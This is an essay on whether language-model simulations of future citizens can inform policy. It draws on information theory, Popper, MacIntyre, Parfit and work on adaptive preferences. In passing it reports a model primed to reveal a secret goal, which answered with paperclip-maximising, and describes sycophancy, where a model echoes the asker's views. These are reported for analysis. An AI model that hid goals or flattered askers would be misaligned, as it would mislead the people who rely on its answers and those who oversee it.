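# The circularity of consulting simulated future people

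## What it means to consult a simulated person from the future

A simulated future person is a language model instructed to answer as someone living at a stated later date. A user might tell the model that it is a 34-year-old nurse in Rotterdam in 2075 and ask it about pensions, meat or immigration. The model replies fluently in the first person and includes details of the nurse's life. Some researchers and public bodies see this as a way to include later generations in decisions that will bind them. The main objection is that the method is circular, because people of the past and present wrote nearly everything the model draws on. The simulated nurse may therefore present opinions from the 2020s as those of 2075.

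Consulting simulated future people is appealing because people not yet born cannot fill in a questionnaire, vote or attend a hearing, although a decision about a reservoir or a nuclear waste store may affect them more than anyone alive. Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (Stanford PACS, 2024) describes a proposal by Scheuermann and Aristidou called "AI Voice", in which AI systems act as proxies for silent stakeholders: nature, animals and future generations. Scheuermann and Aristidou accept that the models carry biases, which they would reduce by involving experts in development, being open about how the systems are applied, and teaching the public more about AI and data. But while an expert can correct a model's description of a wetland, nobody has comparable expertise in what people will care about in 2075.

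Unlike a simulated panel from 2075, which cannot be checked against real people until then, a simulation of absent living people can in principle be checked now. Fulay, Dimitrakopoulou and Roy (2025) built a tool that transcribes a discussion as it happens and simulates contributions from relevant stakeholders who are not in the room. Participants and facilitators found it useful in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Anyone there who doubted a simulated contribution could in principle have asked a real stakeholder of that kind. Survey simulation, in which a model answers a questionnaire in place of real respondents, can be checked the same way.

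### From training text to a citizen of 2075

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they give it the openings of documents (books, news articles, forum threads) and adjust its internal numbers until it is good at predicting what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why a model trained this way learns to represent characters as well as grammar. They gave a model that had only been pre-trained the start of a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to account for what each of them wants and what Linda does not know. On their account, the model comes to resemble an author with a very large cast, drawn from the real people, fictional characters and machines in the training text.

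The usual word for a simulated person is "persona". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, as long as their values stay consistent.

Post-training, the second stage, turns the text predictor into an assistant with consistent manners and views. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists what it may include: further training on curated conversations, rewards from a scoring model trained on human judgements, and training against a written specification of conduct. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, states in its model report of October 2 that it post-trains them towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. There is some evidence that this stage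 selects from characters the model has already learned more than it creates new ones. Researchers can locate a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the default assistant from other characters, and Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists before post-training, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human types. They are unsure how fully the persona view explains assistants.

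The prompt comes last. It is the text that the user or the operator of a service supplies, and it changes which continuations are probable. Before post-training became routine, a prompt of fourteen sample conversations was enough to make a raw text predictor behave as a rudimentary assistant. In the same way, adding a date, a place or a character, such as "2075", "Rotterdam" or "nurse", makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

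Simulating a person from a past date can work strikingly well, because people who lived then left documents. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that was fine-tuned only on archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did between 1876 and 1889. The bird names pointed to a nineteenth-century speaker, and the model's original training text contained many such speakers. It contained nothing written in 2075, only forecasts, science fiction, manifestos and a great deal of ordinary talk from earlier years. Another of their examples suggests what happens when a model has no real examples to draw on. They started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal it must not reveal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock motif from stories about machines that take over the world. The analogy with future citizens is loose, but a model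 asked to simulate a type of person nobody has met may well draw on stock figures in the same way.

Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives a cutoff of May 2026 for the model of that name, released on July 24, 2026. Web search partly overcomes this limit, and Mistral's help page *Search the web* presents it as the way to do so. As Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes, the model issues a query, the service runs it, and the results go into the model's input, where they act as an extension of the prompt. In October 2026, search can close a gap of about five months for Claude Opus 5, but it can't cover the remaining 49 years to 2075 because it reaches only pages already published.

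### The argument in six steps

The charge of circularity runs as follows.

1. The answers of a simulated future person depend only on the training text, the post-training and the prompt. (Fact.)
2. All three come from the past or the present. (Fact.)
3. Future values may differ from today's in ways that these materials do not settle. (Conjecture, though a plausible one.)
4. So the answers may only reflect the present. (Inference, as strong as step 3 and no stronger.)
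5. Users take the answers as independent evidence about the future. (Conjecture about users, which researchers can test.)
6. Decisions built on the answers then hold values where they are. (Conjecture.)

This chain contains three charges, and any of them can hold without the others. The first (steps 1 to 4) is that the simulation reflects the present, the second (step 5) is that people take it for foresight, and the third (step 6) is that relying on it slows or steers moral change. A workshop could consult a panel that merely reflects the present without harm if everyone knew that it did. A panel that correctly forecast the values of 2075 might still steer a society towards them once a government had published the result.

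The first two steps follow from how the systems work, and doubts about the persona account do not affect them. A model has no source of information about the world other than its training and its prompt, provided that "prompt" covers everything in its input, including search results. Anthropic's training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 includes synthetic data generated by other models, but those models also learned from existing text. Post-training and the prompt visibly affect what a model says. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases with no added instructions and in 60.2% on the company's own website, where standing instructions direct it to engage even-handedly. The answers of a simulated citizen of 2075 on the same model would also depend on whatever instructions a company had written in 2026.

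A little notation shows how much follows from this. Let *X* stand for the training text, the post-training and the prompt together, *A* for the panel's answer, and *V* for what people in 2075 will in fact value. Given *X*, the only thing that varies from one run to the next is a random draw among likely words, and that draw has no connection with 2075. Information theory then yields

I(*A*; *V*) ≤ I(*X*; *V*),

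where I(*A*; *V*) measures how far knowledge of *A* reduces uncertainty about *V*. The name of this result is the data-processing inequality. In words: the panel cannot carry more information about 2075 than the present-day material behind it.

The inequality sets a ceiling but does not put it at zero. An almanac gives next year's tides from past observations alone, and nobody calls it circular. The inequality also compares the panel with the whole of the training text, which no council or ministry has read. A simulation might therefore give its users information that is new to them, such as an early sign of change, even though it adds nothing to what is already in print. The argument needs step 3 to get from "made of present material" to "only reflects present opinion".

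*Artificial Utopia* (Oswald, March 2025) comes close to stating that step as a research problem. It proposes an agenda for testing more democratic institutions in simulation before anyone risks them in practice, with citizens' assemblies and worker-governed firms as its two examples. Oswald is interested in language models because they would give simulated citizens speech, which earlier simulations mostly left out. But the models learn from the text of particular contemporary cultures, and he questions how well they can represent changes in values. He calls it "an unsolved problem" whether they can represent the shift that an assembly or a cooperative might cause, and he asks which properties of a model one would measure to find out.

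Oswald is concerned with how an institution changes its members, not with people from the future. His case is easier because assemblies and cooperatives already exist, so a researcher could measure members' values before and after they take part and compare the results with a simulation. Even there, the change can run against common expectation, as in an experiment he cites where an assembly left its participants more polarised. A simulated panel from 2075 would have to be right about the combined effect of half a century of such influences. Oswald's paper states this difficulty clearly, but it includes no test of its own and so is not evidence that models fail.

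He also argues that present political and economic conditions limit what people can reimagine, and that their tools are shaped by the purposes they first served, as game theory was by its use on conflicts. Prompts and questionnaires are limited in the same way, because officials in 2026 will ask the citizen of 2075 about the disputes of 2026. If people in 2075 care most about something nobody thought to ask about, the panel will have no occasion to bring it up, however good the model is.

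### One opinion counted twice

Step 5 concerns what people do with the answers. Suppose a town council is considering permanently closing the centre to private cars. In its survey, 60% of residents support the closure. The council then commissions a simulated panel "from 2075", a thousand personas of varied age and occupation, and 64% of them approve. Councillors read in a report that today's residents and tomorrow's agree, and that support will if anything grow. But the two results may amount to only one source of evidence, because the model learned from years of articles and forum posts about cars in towns, the same debate that shaped the residents' views. If the model had web search, it may also have retrieved the council's published survey.

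Some figures, also invented, show the size of the mistake. Suppose the councillors start with even odds that most residents in 2075 will be glad of the closure, and reasonably treat the survey as doubling those odds to two to one, or 67%. If the panel were separate evidence of equal strength, it would double them again to four to one, or 80%. If the panel only repeats the survey's findings, the right figure is still 67%, and counting both overstates the probability by 13 points.

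A larger panel would measure the model's own tendency to approve more precisely, with a margin of error of about three points for a thousand personas and about one point for ten thousand, but it would not show how close that tendency is to the opinions of 2075. The rise from 60% to 64% is not a trend either, since the wording of the prompt or the developer's post-training could account for it. The council could learn more by running the same panel with the date set to 2026. If that also gave 64%, setting the date to 2075 would have had no effect on the result. If it gave 55%, the date would have made a difference, but the council would still have to ask whether the nine points reflected a well-founded forecast or a convention of science fiction.

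How often real users reason like this council is an empirical question, but some do not. The EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) records that participants in the European Commission's conversations with AI-voiced citizens of 2040 objected that nobody knows much about such citizens' values.

Step 6 is the furthest from established fact because it requires three things to be true. Simulated panels must substantially influence decisions, those decisions must affect what people come to value, and the effect must be to keep values where they are. The extreme outcome would be lock-in, a state in which a society's values stop changing or can no longer easily change. In the invented town, by contrast, the council might close the centre because of the 64%, children might grow up without traffic there, and most residents might approve by 2075. The panel would then look like a good forecast,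 although its answer had helped to bring about the opinion it seemed to predict. The inequality above does not cover that case because it assumes that the answer has no influence on *V*.

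## Whether present-day text can contain future values

The charge that a simulation only reflects the present depends on step 3, the conjecture that today's materials do not determine the values of 2075. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued more broadly that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries whose content nobody can know beforehand. If he was right, nobody can predict future values either, where they depend on discoveries still to come.

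### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that history develops according to laws, and that a scientist who found those laws could foretell its next stages. He called this belief historicism and counted Marxism as an example. The main text of the book argues only that historicism is a poor method. In the preface, as *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, he claimed to have gone further and refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the refutation is short:

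1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper defends this step by arguing that anyone who worked out today what they will discover tomorrow would be making the discovery today, not predicting it. He applied this to human scientists, calculating machines, and whole societies of either. On his view, neither being a machine nor having processed more text than any scholar could read exempts a language model.

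The first step of Popper's argument needs more care when applied to values than he gave it, since he was writing about history as a whole. Some changes in values follow from new knowledge, but others may not. A population that comes to rank equality above loyalty has not necessarily discovered anything, because it already had both ideas. Popper's argument applies to that kind of change only indirectly, when a new invention or finding triggers it.

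The conclusion is also narrower than it seems, as Popper acknowledged. He allowed for predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, such as those economists make, and limited his refutation to developments that new knowledge may affect. Mises Wire, an online magazine of the free-market Mises Institute, mentions a related defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. A simulated future person could make the same defence. "If cultured meat becomes much cheaper than farmed meat, most people will come to disapprove of slaughter" is a conditional prediction, so Popper's argument does not rule it out, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

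The argument is also fairly weak against short-range predictions, because less new knowledge accumulates in five years than in fifty. It therefore applies less to a panel set in 2031 than to one set in 2075. But planners of reservoirs and nuclear waste stores would most like to consult the distant panel, and they would like an unconditional prediction of what people will want.

### MacIntyre's wheel

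The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. It shows that predicting an invention in full amounts to making it. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first speaker describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel in the next ten years, because the first speaker has just invented it by describing it.

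MacIntyre restricts the claim to radically new concepts. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before engineers had built them, but the concept was not radically new, because anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two. MacIntyre also excludes lucky guesses, since he is concerned with predictions that have rational grounds. Language models are good at combining existing ideas, so a simulated citizen of 2075 who defends the right of rivers to vote is not a counterexample to his claim. If one such invention out of thousands turned out to be right, that would not be a counterexample either.

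He also applied the argument to radical innovations outside technology, such as the invention of tragedy at Athens, Kant's theory of knowledge and Luther's doctrine that faith alone justifies the sinner. Luther's doctrine is the most relevant here because it changed what large populations cared about and were prepared to fight over.

It is less clear how many changes in values are radical in this sense. Once somebody invents something, others can usually describe it in older terms (a wheel is a disc that turns on a stick), so whether a concept counts as radically new may depend on who is describing it and when. The argument also rules out only a full description. Someone in the Stone Age could have predicted that people would find easier ways to move heavy loads, without saying how. MacIntyre himself accepts that researchers can sometimes explain how often discoveries occur in a given period.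 Similarly, a forecaster in 2026 could say with some confidence that people in 2075 will have moral concerns nobody has today, without being able to name any of them.

A second argument in the book is weaker. MacIntyre appeals to a theorem of the logician Alonzo Church to show that no program could pick out some of the mathematical statements that will receive their first proof in the next ten years. Church's theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement, so it leaves room for a fallible program that identifies some provable statements and misses others. MacIntyre concedes that logicians dispute his premise, and says he has no proof that human affairs must stay unpredictable.

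*After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a study outline from Dallas Baptist University, summarises MacIntyre's chapter on the social sciences, which gives four sources of unpredictability. One is conceptual innovation. Another is that people cannot predict their own choices before making them, which also limits how well they can predict the futures of others whom those choices will affect. The remaining two are rivals' attempts to mislead each other and accidents, such as the cold that, in MacIntyre's telling, led Napoleon to delegate command at Waterloo. MacIntyre also considered computers able to simulate a wide range of human behaviour, and concluded that all four sources would limit them as they limit people.

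He also listed some things that are predictable. People keep to schedules, catch more colds in winter and live under the laws of nature. Society has causal regularities too. In nineteenth- and twentieth-century Britain and Germany, for example, class largely determined what schooling a person could get. He said such generalisations hold "characteristically and for the most part", with exceptions that nobody can specify beforehand. "Most parents in 2075 will want their children to be safe" is a good prediction of this type.

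This position is more moderate than the one he took nine years earlier. *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), his first statement of the argument, concludes in its abstract that attempts to construct scientific explanations in those fields are bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected the argument, objecting that if it were correct there could never be any social science. *After Virtue* largely avoids this objection by allowing that people can explain afterwards what they could not have predicted, and that rough generalisations are a respectable product of research.

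The philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but gave a different reason why many human events are unpredictable. In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), he argued that people's interpretations of themselves are part of what makes those events what they are. This reason may matter more for values. Suppose that people who now think of foreign aid as charity come to think of it as repaying a debt. The payments might stay the same while their moral meaning changed completely, and the change would need no invention, since "charity" and "debt" are both old words.

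### The information bound and the weather forecast

The data-processing inequality, I(*A*; *V*) ≤ I(*X*; *V*), applies whether or not future values involve new concepts. As before, *X* is the present-day material behind the model, *A* is the simulated answer and *V* is what people in 2075 will value. The quantity I(*A*; *V*), known as mutual information, is the uncertainty about *V* before anyone sees the answer, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

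I(*A*; *V*) = H(*V*) − H(*V* | *A*).

H stands for uncertainty measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The vertical bar means "once we know". The inequality follows because *A* depends on *V* only through *X*, so that whatever *X* reveals about *V* divides into two parts:

I(*X*; *V*) = I(*A*; *V*) + I(*X*; *V* | *A*).

The first part is the information about *V* that the answer conveys. The second is what someone could still learn about *V* from the original material after hearing the answer. The second part cannot be negative, so the inequality holds.

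Suppose the question is whether most people in 2075 will condemn keeping pets, and that the chances are even, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. Suppose also that an ideal reader of everything in *X* would answer correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer was true. The uncertainty remaining after that reader's answer is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, so *X* contains about 0.28 bits of information on the question. A simulated panel that gave the ideal reader's answer but reversed it at random one time in ten would be right 74% of the time and provide about 0.17 bits. A panel that approved of pets regardless of what *X* contained would provide no information.

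Like a tide table, a weather forecast uses only past and present measurements, so the same bound applies to it. The forecast is still useful because a computer combines today's measurements with equations describing how air and water move.

A simulation that only repeats current opinion can still be right about the future most of the time, because many values persist. Most people condemn murder in 2026, and they will very probably condemn it in 2075. To add anything to a no-change forecast, which predicts that current values will persist, a simulation must also have learned something about how values change.

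Values are harder to forecast than the weather. Meteorologists have equations derived from physics and can check their forecasts every day. Nobody has comparable equations for values, and the 250 years from 1776 to 2026 contain only five separate periods on which to test a fifty-year forecast. Researchers can get more cases by looking at many countries and issues, but these cases influence one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

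To calculate how much an answer reduces uncertainty about *V*, somebody has to list what *V* might be. A concept that nobody has yet, as the wheel once was, can appear on the list only under a label such as "something else". The calculation works for pets because pets and objections to keeping them already exist.

### What the texts record about change

Today's texts contain much more than today's majority opinion. They include minority views and unfinished arguments, describe cultures with different priorities, and record how values changed in the past. A model trained on them has at least some material for learning how values change.

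*Axiological Futurism* (Danaher, 2021) proposes a systematic study of how human values could change in future. The name comes from axiology, the theory of what is good and bad. Danaher thinks the basic mechanics of such change are fairly simple. A society can change who counts morally, as happened when women gained the vote. It can start or stop regarding something as good or bad, as when many industrial societies stopped regarding sex before marriage as bad. It can also rank the same goods and evils differently.

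He divides the causes into intellectual and material ones, which usually act on each other. An intellectual cause may be an inconsistency in what people already believe. Many people today accept that animal suffering is bad but eat meat from factory farms, and a model could work out where that belief leads if applied consistently. But logic alone is not enough to predict whether people will give up the belief, stop eating the meat, or carry on as they are.

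Danaher's main example of a material cause is the historian Ian Morris's theory that values follow the way a society captures energy. In Morris's scheme, foragers have little control over their food supply, so they share it, remain fairly equal and tolerate much violence. Farmers own land, depend on hard manual labour and pass property down through families, which leads them to justify hierarchy and restrict women's sexuality. Societies that burn fossil fuels support large, mobile urban populations, favour political and gender equality and tolerate little violence. If the theory is right, someone who knew how a future society would get its energy could partly predict its values.

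Danaher then proposes, as informed speculation, a different model in which the main influence on values over the coming decades is whether a society relies on the intelligence of individuals, groups or machines. Each kind of intelligence would encourage values that protect it. Danaher and Morris draw on much the same historical record but identify different causes, so their models could lead to different forecasts. A language model trained on Morris's book and Danaher's article would have both patterns in its training data, but nothing in either text establishes which one will hold until 2075.

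Differences between living cultures are another kind of evidence. Danaher cites work contrasting Buddhist communities, which tend to play down the individual self and righteous anger, with Western liberal ones, which value both. He also suggests that Japan, where robots are more common and more readily accepted than in most Western societies, may show how attitudes could change elsewhere. Such comparisons can show what is possible, but they are weaker evidence about what will happen, since another country may adopt Japan's robots without adopting its attitudes to them.

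Human psychology may limit which values people could come to hold. Danaher mentions moral foundations theory, which identifies five or six basic dimensions in people's moral judgements, and a rival theory that traces morality to seven problems of cooperation. If either is roughly right, the values of 2075 would be new arrangements of familiar elements, and present-day texts would contain most of what a simulation needs to describe them. However, the simulation could not use either theory to predict which arrangement to expect.

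Danaher does not claim that the patterns allow precise forecasts. He accepts Popper's objections that human history happens only once, that people react to predictions about themselves, and that research can rule out some futures but cannot narrow them down to one. He therefore aims to map a range of scenarios for which people can plan. A language model suits that aim reasonably well, since it can easily produce many different citizens of 2075. But that does not justify treating any one of them as the likely citizen, or reading the share of them who approve of a policy as a forecast of public support.

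The record of past change is also biased by hindsight, which MacIntyre's book illustrates with a board game based on the Battle of Gettysburg. A moderately good player can win on the Confederate side, although Robert E. Lee lost the real battle. The player knows from the start how long the preliminary stages will last, which units will arrive and where the fighting will stop, while Lee did not even know that he was about to fight the Battle of Gettysburg. MacIntyre makes the same criticism of a 1968 computer simulation of the Vietnam War, whose predictions proved wrong when the Tet offensive began.

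A language model learns about past moral changes largely from people who knew how they ended. Histories of abolition cover the abolitionists at length because they won, while far fewer people have written about reformers of the same decades who failed. A model trained on such texts could easily overestimate how often determined moral minorities win, because historians tend to write about the ones that did. To remove this hindsight, some researchers have trained a model only on text from before 1931.

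### Values a few people hold and values that need new concepts

Whether present-day text can contain a future value depends largely on what sort of value it is. A few people voiced opposition to slavery long before most people shared it. Danaher notes that some people may always have contested slavery, and he cites a passage of the *Politics* in which Aristotle reports that others consider the rule of masters over slaves contrary to nature, and therefore unjust. A model trained on Greek texts of the fourth century BC could in principle have simulated a future citizen who condemned slavery, since the opinion and a reason for it were both in writing.

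The duty to limit one's carbon emissions is different. Nobody in 1700 could have held it, because scientists only worked out in the nineteenth century that a gas from burning coal might warm the planet. A citizen of 2026 simulated from text written in 1700 could have objected to burning coal because the smoke was dirty. To object because it warms the planet, the model would have had to make a scientific discovery, which would have been an invention of the kind in the Stone Age conversation.

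The contrast is imperfect, because people who worry about their emissions are partly applying a very old rule against harming others. Danaher distinguishes abstract values such as justice, which may last for centuries, from the specific forms people give them, such as progressive taxation. A text from 1700 could contain the abstract value behind concern for the climate without containing the concern itself. Policy usually depends on the specific form. A government that knew only that future people would disapprove of harm could not tell from that whether they would object to burning coal.

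For values of the first kind, the difficulty is identifying which existing opinions will spread. Aristotle's contemporaries also held many minority opinions that never spread, and more than two thousand years passed before most governments abolished slavery. Texts that recorded the early opposition to slavery did not show when it would succeed. Today, likewise, some writers argue that moral concern should extend to robots, and others emphatically reject the idea. A model can attribute either view to a citizen of 2075 with equal fluency, and a view's presence in print gives no reason to choose it over its opposite.

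Nobody can give a present-day example of the second kind of failure, a missing concept, because naming the concept would supply it. This makes the failure hard to notice. If a panel picked the wrong minority view, its users could still argue about the subject it had raised. But they would see no gap where a concept was missing, because the panel would answer every question in terms they already understand.

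### What models absorb, and what post-training changes

What a particular model learns from the texts is a separate question from what they contain. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that models absorb human values along with knowledge when they learn the statistical patterns of human writing. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences for some options over others, and holds that people are unaware of most of their own. Nobody could write these unconscious values down as rules for a machine, but they affect what people write, so a model can learn them from the text.

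If Heylighen is right, instructing a model to answer from 2075 may change the opinions in its output on topics that people associate with the future, such as robots or climate. The instruction is less likely to change preferences so ordinary that writers never mention them, because nothing in the prompt points to them. The simulated nurse in Rotterdam might have new views about meat but still judge careers by the standards of the 2020s. Heylighen's paper is a theoretical argument and does not measure how strong such preferences are in any model.

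His account of where values come from also gives some support to the view that present-day text can contain future values. He traces values to the needs of living things, which have to find food, avoid injury and repair themselves to survive. People dislike pain, hunger, cold and exclusion, and fifty years of cultural change will hardly alter that. A simulated citizen who wants to be warm and to have friends is probably accurate, but governments don't need a simulation to learn this.

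The main reply to the claim about absorption is that a finished model need not express the values of its training text. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, includes this claim in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of views then common among developers. Post-training can move a model's answers far from the average of what people have written online, so a charge of circularity is wrong if it assumes that a model can only return that average.

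Bowman also points out that human performance is not an upper limit for a model trained on human writing. Such a model learns from far more text than any person could read, and models were already much better than people at guessing the next word of a passage. A model might therefore learn patterns in how values change that no historian has described, which would be consistent with the information bound. Researchers can test whether this happens by having models forecast recorded changes in opinion.

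Post-training moves a model away from the average of past texts, but not necessarily towards the values of 2075, because it reflects the judgement of people alive now. It may bring the model closer to those future values if these people's views later spread, and will take it further away if their views fade. Nobody can measure the model's distance from the values of 2075 to find out which has happened.

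Developers do not fully control the direction either. Bowman reported in 2023 that no technique for steering a model was reliable. He also described sycophancy, a model's tendency to answer questions of opinion in a way that flatters the asker's stated beliefs. A simulated citizen of 2075 with this tendency could depart from the average of its training text and still return the present opinion of the official who wrote the question.

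## Future people whose values depend on today's choice

Even if a developer solved all these problems and built a panel that predicted perfectly what people in 2075 will value, officials who consulted it would face a second circularity. The decision they ask about will help determine who is alive in 2075 and what those people care about, so any approval the panel reports is partly a product of the decision. This circularity does not come from old training text, and officials would face it even if they could ask the people of 2075 directly.

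The information bound treated *V*, what people in 2075 will value, as a single unknown quantity. If today's choice affects *V*, each option leads to a different *V*. We could describe each *V* perfectly and still not know which one should count.

### Different policies, different people

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1983) compared two disasters. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. In the other, a community adopts a risky energy policy for a slightly higher standard of living, and a similar disaster follows two centuries later. The technician made his victims worse off, since the same people would have been born if he had checked the tank, but the community's choice changed who was born.

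The reason is that who is born depends on when conception happens. If your parents had conceived a child a month later, that child would have grown from different cells and would not have been you. An energy policy affects where people work, whom they marry and when they have children. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, when television closed down an hour early, altering the timing of thousands of conceptions. He suggests that such effects spread until, after two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. He asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways. The victims of the risky policy have lives worth living and would never have existed without it, so the choice was not worse for any of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

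Parfit still thought the risky policy was open to objection, and he was inclined to think the objection was as strong as it would be if the same people would have lived either way. He tested this on two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women, so that each year 1,000 children escape a disability. The other advises women to postpone conception for two months, so that each year 1,000 children without the disability are born instead of 1,000 different children with it. He was inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile. To defend this, he had to claim that an outcome is bad when the people in it have worse lives than other people who might have lived in their place. He admitted that the principle was unfamiliar and that he had no adequate reply to people who rejected it.

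The law professor Gregory Crespi drew the opposite conclusion in *What's Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?* (2007). He reasoned from secular premises on which an act matters morally only through its effects on specific people. On those premises, he argued, we owe distant generations nothing, even if we drop our most radioactive waste into the Pacific in barrels that might last 200 years. He still thought governments should respect living people's wish to spare their descendants. One step in his argument is that distant future people would endorse any policy we chose, because they would owe their existence to it. If he is right, a simulated panel of them would approve every option, so its answer would not help us choose.

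That step seems too quick. A woman poisoned by a leaking barrel can be glad to be alive and still condemn the people who dumped it. A simulated citizen asked whether she is glad of the decision may not separate being glad to be alive from approving of the decision, so questions about what harms her are likely to be more useful.

In a panel set in 2075, the non-identity problem affects some members more than others. Anyone over 49 was alive in 2026, so their existence does not depend on a decision made that year. A 34-year-old nurse on the panel would be born in 2041, and if the decision changed her parents' lives enough, they would have a different child instead. A nuclear waste store must last thousands of years, and in a panel of people living that far ahead, the problem would affect every member.

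### Wanting what one has

Even people who would exist either way may come to like whatever they get. In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox sees ripe grapes that he cannot reach and declares them too green. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable to introduce adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted to what they can get. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his opinion is a poor justification for withholding them. Yet a utilitarian who judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants would see no loss in withholding them. Elster adds that if preferences adapted without limit, they would give a government no guidance, because anything it did would satisfy them.

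*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adapted preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal can distinguish the good ones from the bad. Someone who gave up driving because she couldn't afford it would presumably pass this test if she later thought it over and still preferred the bus. The test is much less useful for simulated people, because a language model will write a thoughtful appraisal for either a contented motorist or a contented cyclist on request.

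### Two contented towns

Suppose a town council must decide in 2026 whether to build new suburbs reachable only by car or to remove all cars from the town. It commissions a perfect simulation of the residents of 2075 under each plan and asks both groups to rate both towns out of 100. The average ratings, which are invented, are as follows.

| Who is judging | Rating of the car town | Rating of the car-free town |
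|---|---|---|
| Residents of the car town | 78 | 35 |
| Residents of the car-free town | 30 | 81 |

The residents of each town approve of their own town. Those in the car town grew up with garages and large gardens, and many took jobs 40 kilometres away. In the car-free town, small children walk to school alone, and people find old photographs of streets full of parked cars rather ugly.

If the council removed the cars because 81 is higher than 78, it would be relying on scores from different judges rating different towns. The three extra points could mean that the car-free town is better, or that its residents are easier to please. A council that always chose the plan with the higher score would favour any plan that lowered people's expectations enough. Comparing scores within a row keeps the judges the same, but the two rows give opposite rankings.

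In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) examines this kind of reasoning in decisions parents make for their children. One example is an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. Howard argues that predicting "you'll be glad I did it" can't justify a choice on its own. The parent must also predict how the child would feel under the alternative and ask whether each attitude would be reasonable. It would be wrong to compare how glad the child would be in each case, because the choice shapes the values behind the gladness.

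On Howard's account, predicted attitudes can still help. If the residents of the car town had given their own town 45 and the car-free town 70, the car-free town would have scored higher in both rows, and the council would have had a reason to remove the cars. When people would be glad either way, as in the table, the council must decide on other grounds.

Howard also distrusts gladness that may be a way of coping with few options, as the clown's may have been. This concern doesn't clearly favour either town, because the car town limits the options of children and anyone too ill or old to drive, while the car-free town limits those of people who want to live on a remote farm and work in the centre.

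Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, rejects the inference that both plans are acceptable because each received approval. She considers a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a baby now or wait until she is an adult. The girl will love whichever child she has and be glad of her choice, but Harman thinks it would be unreasonable not to wait, because her life will go so much better if she does. The later gladness is reasonable because it comes from love for a particular child, a love she does not yet have at fourteen. Similarly, a woman in the car town may be glad of the suburbs because she met her husband there and their children would not otherwise exist. Her attitude is reasonable, but it gives the council of 2026 no reason to build the suburbs.

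### Standards that both towns share

Complaints common to both towns are more useful than approval. If residents of both complain about noise at night, they share a standard, and the council can ask which town is noisier. A shared complaint may also expose a fault in both plans. If old people have trouble reaching the hospital whether or not there are cars, the council should probably change its plans before choosing between them.

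Some interests, such as avoiding asthma and broken legs, depend very little on which town people grow up in. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a chapter on the textbook site LibreTexts, describes people whose sense of wellbeing is higher than their objective circumstances warrant, which is a good reason to measure health directly. The council could estimate injuries and lung disease with an ordinary model of traffic and air pollution, without simulated citizens. The simulation might still be worthwhile if it revealed a complaint that the planners had overlooked.

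The non-identity problem applies to health too. If the younger residents of the car town have worse lungs, most of them could not have had better ones in the car-free town, because they would not have been born if the council had chosen it. The council therefore needs Parfit's claim about those who might have lived, which he applied only to cases where the same number of people live either way. If the car-free town housed 80,000 people and the car town 60,000, the council would also need a view on whether a larger population is better in itself. Parfit, in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, says that cases with different numbers raise the hardest questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that some theories that explain how an act can be wrong without being bad for anyone lead to the "repugnant conclusion",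 that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

Shared standards may also conflict. If the car town had better access to hospitals but dirtier air, the council would have to weigh one against the other, and the two groups of residents might weigh them differently. The standards are enough to choose between the towns only when one town does at least as well on all of them, or when its advantage is so large that it comes out ahead under any sensible weighting.

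### Forecast values as a target for AI

In *Simulating Values*, a chapter of his online book *Society in Silico*, Max Ghenis of the policy-modelling organisation PolicyEngine suggests aligning AI with the values people will come to hold, rather than those they hold now. Researchers would train models on old surveys and test them on later ones. If the forecasts proved accurate, researchers would use the models to predict what humanity would value after long reflection and without material scarcity, and developers would align AI with those predicted values.

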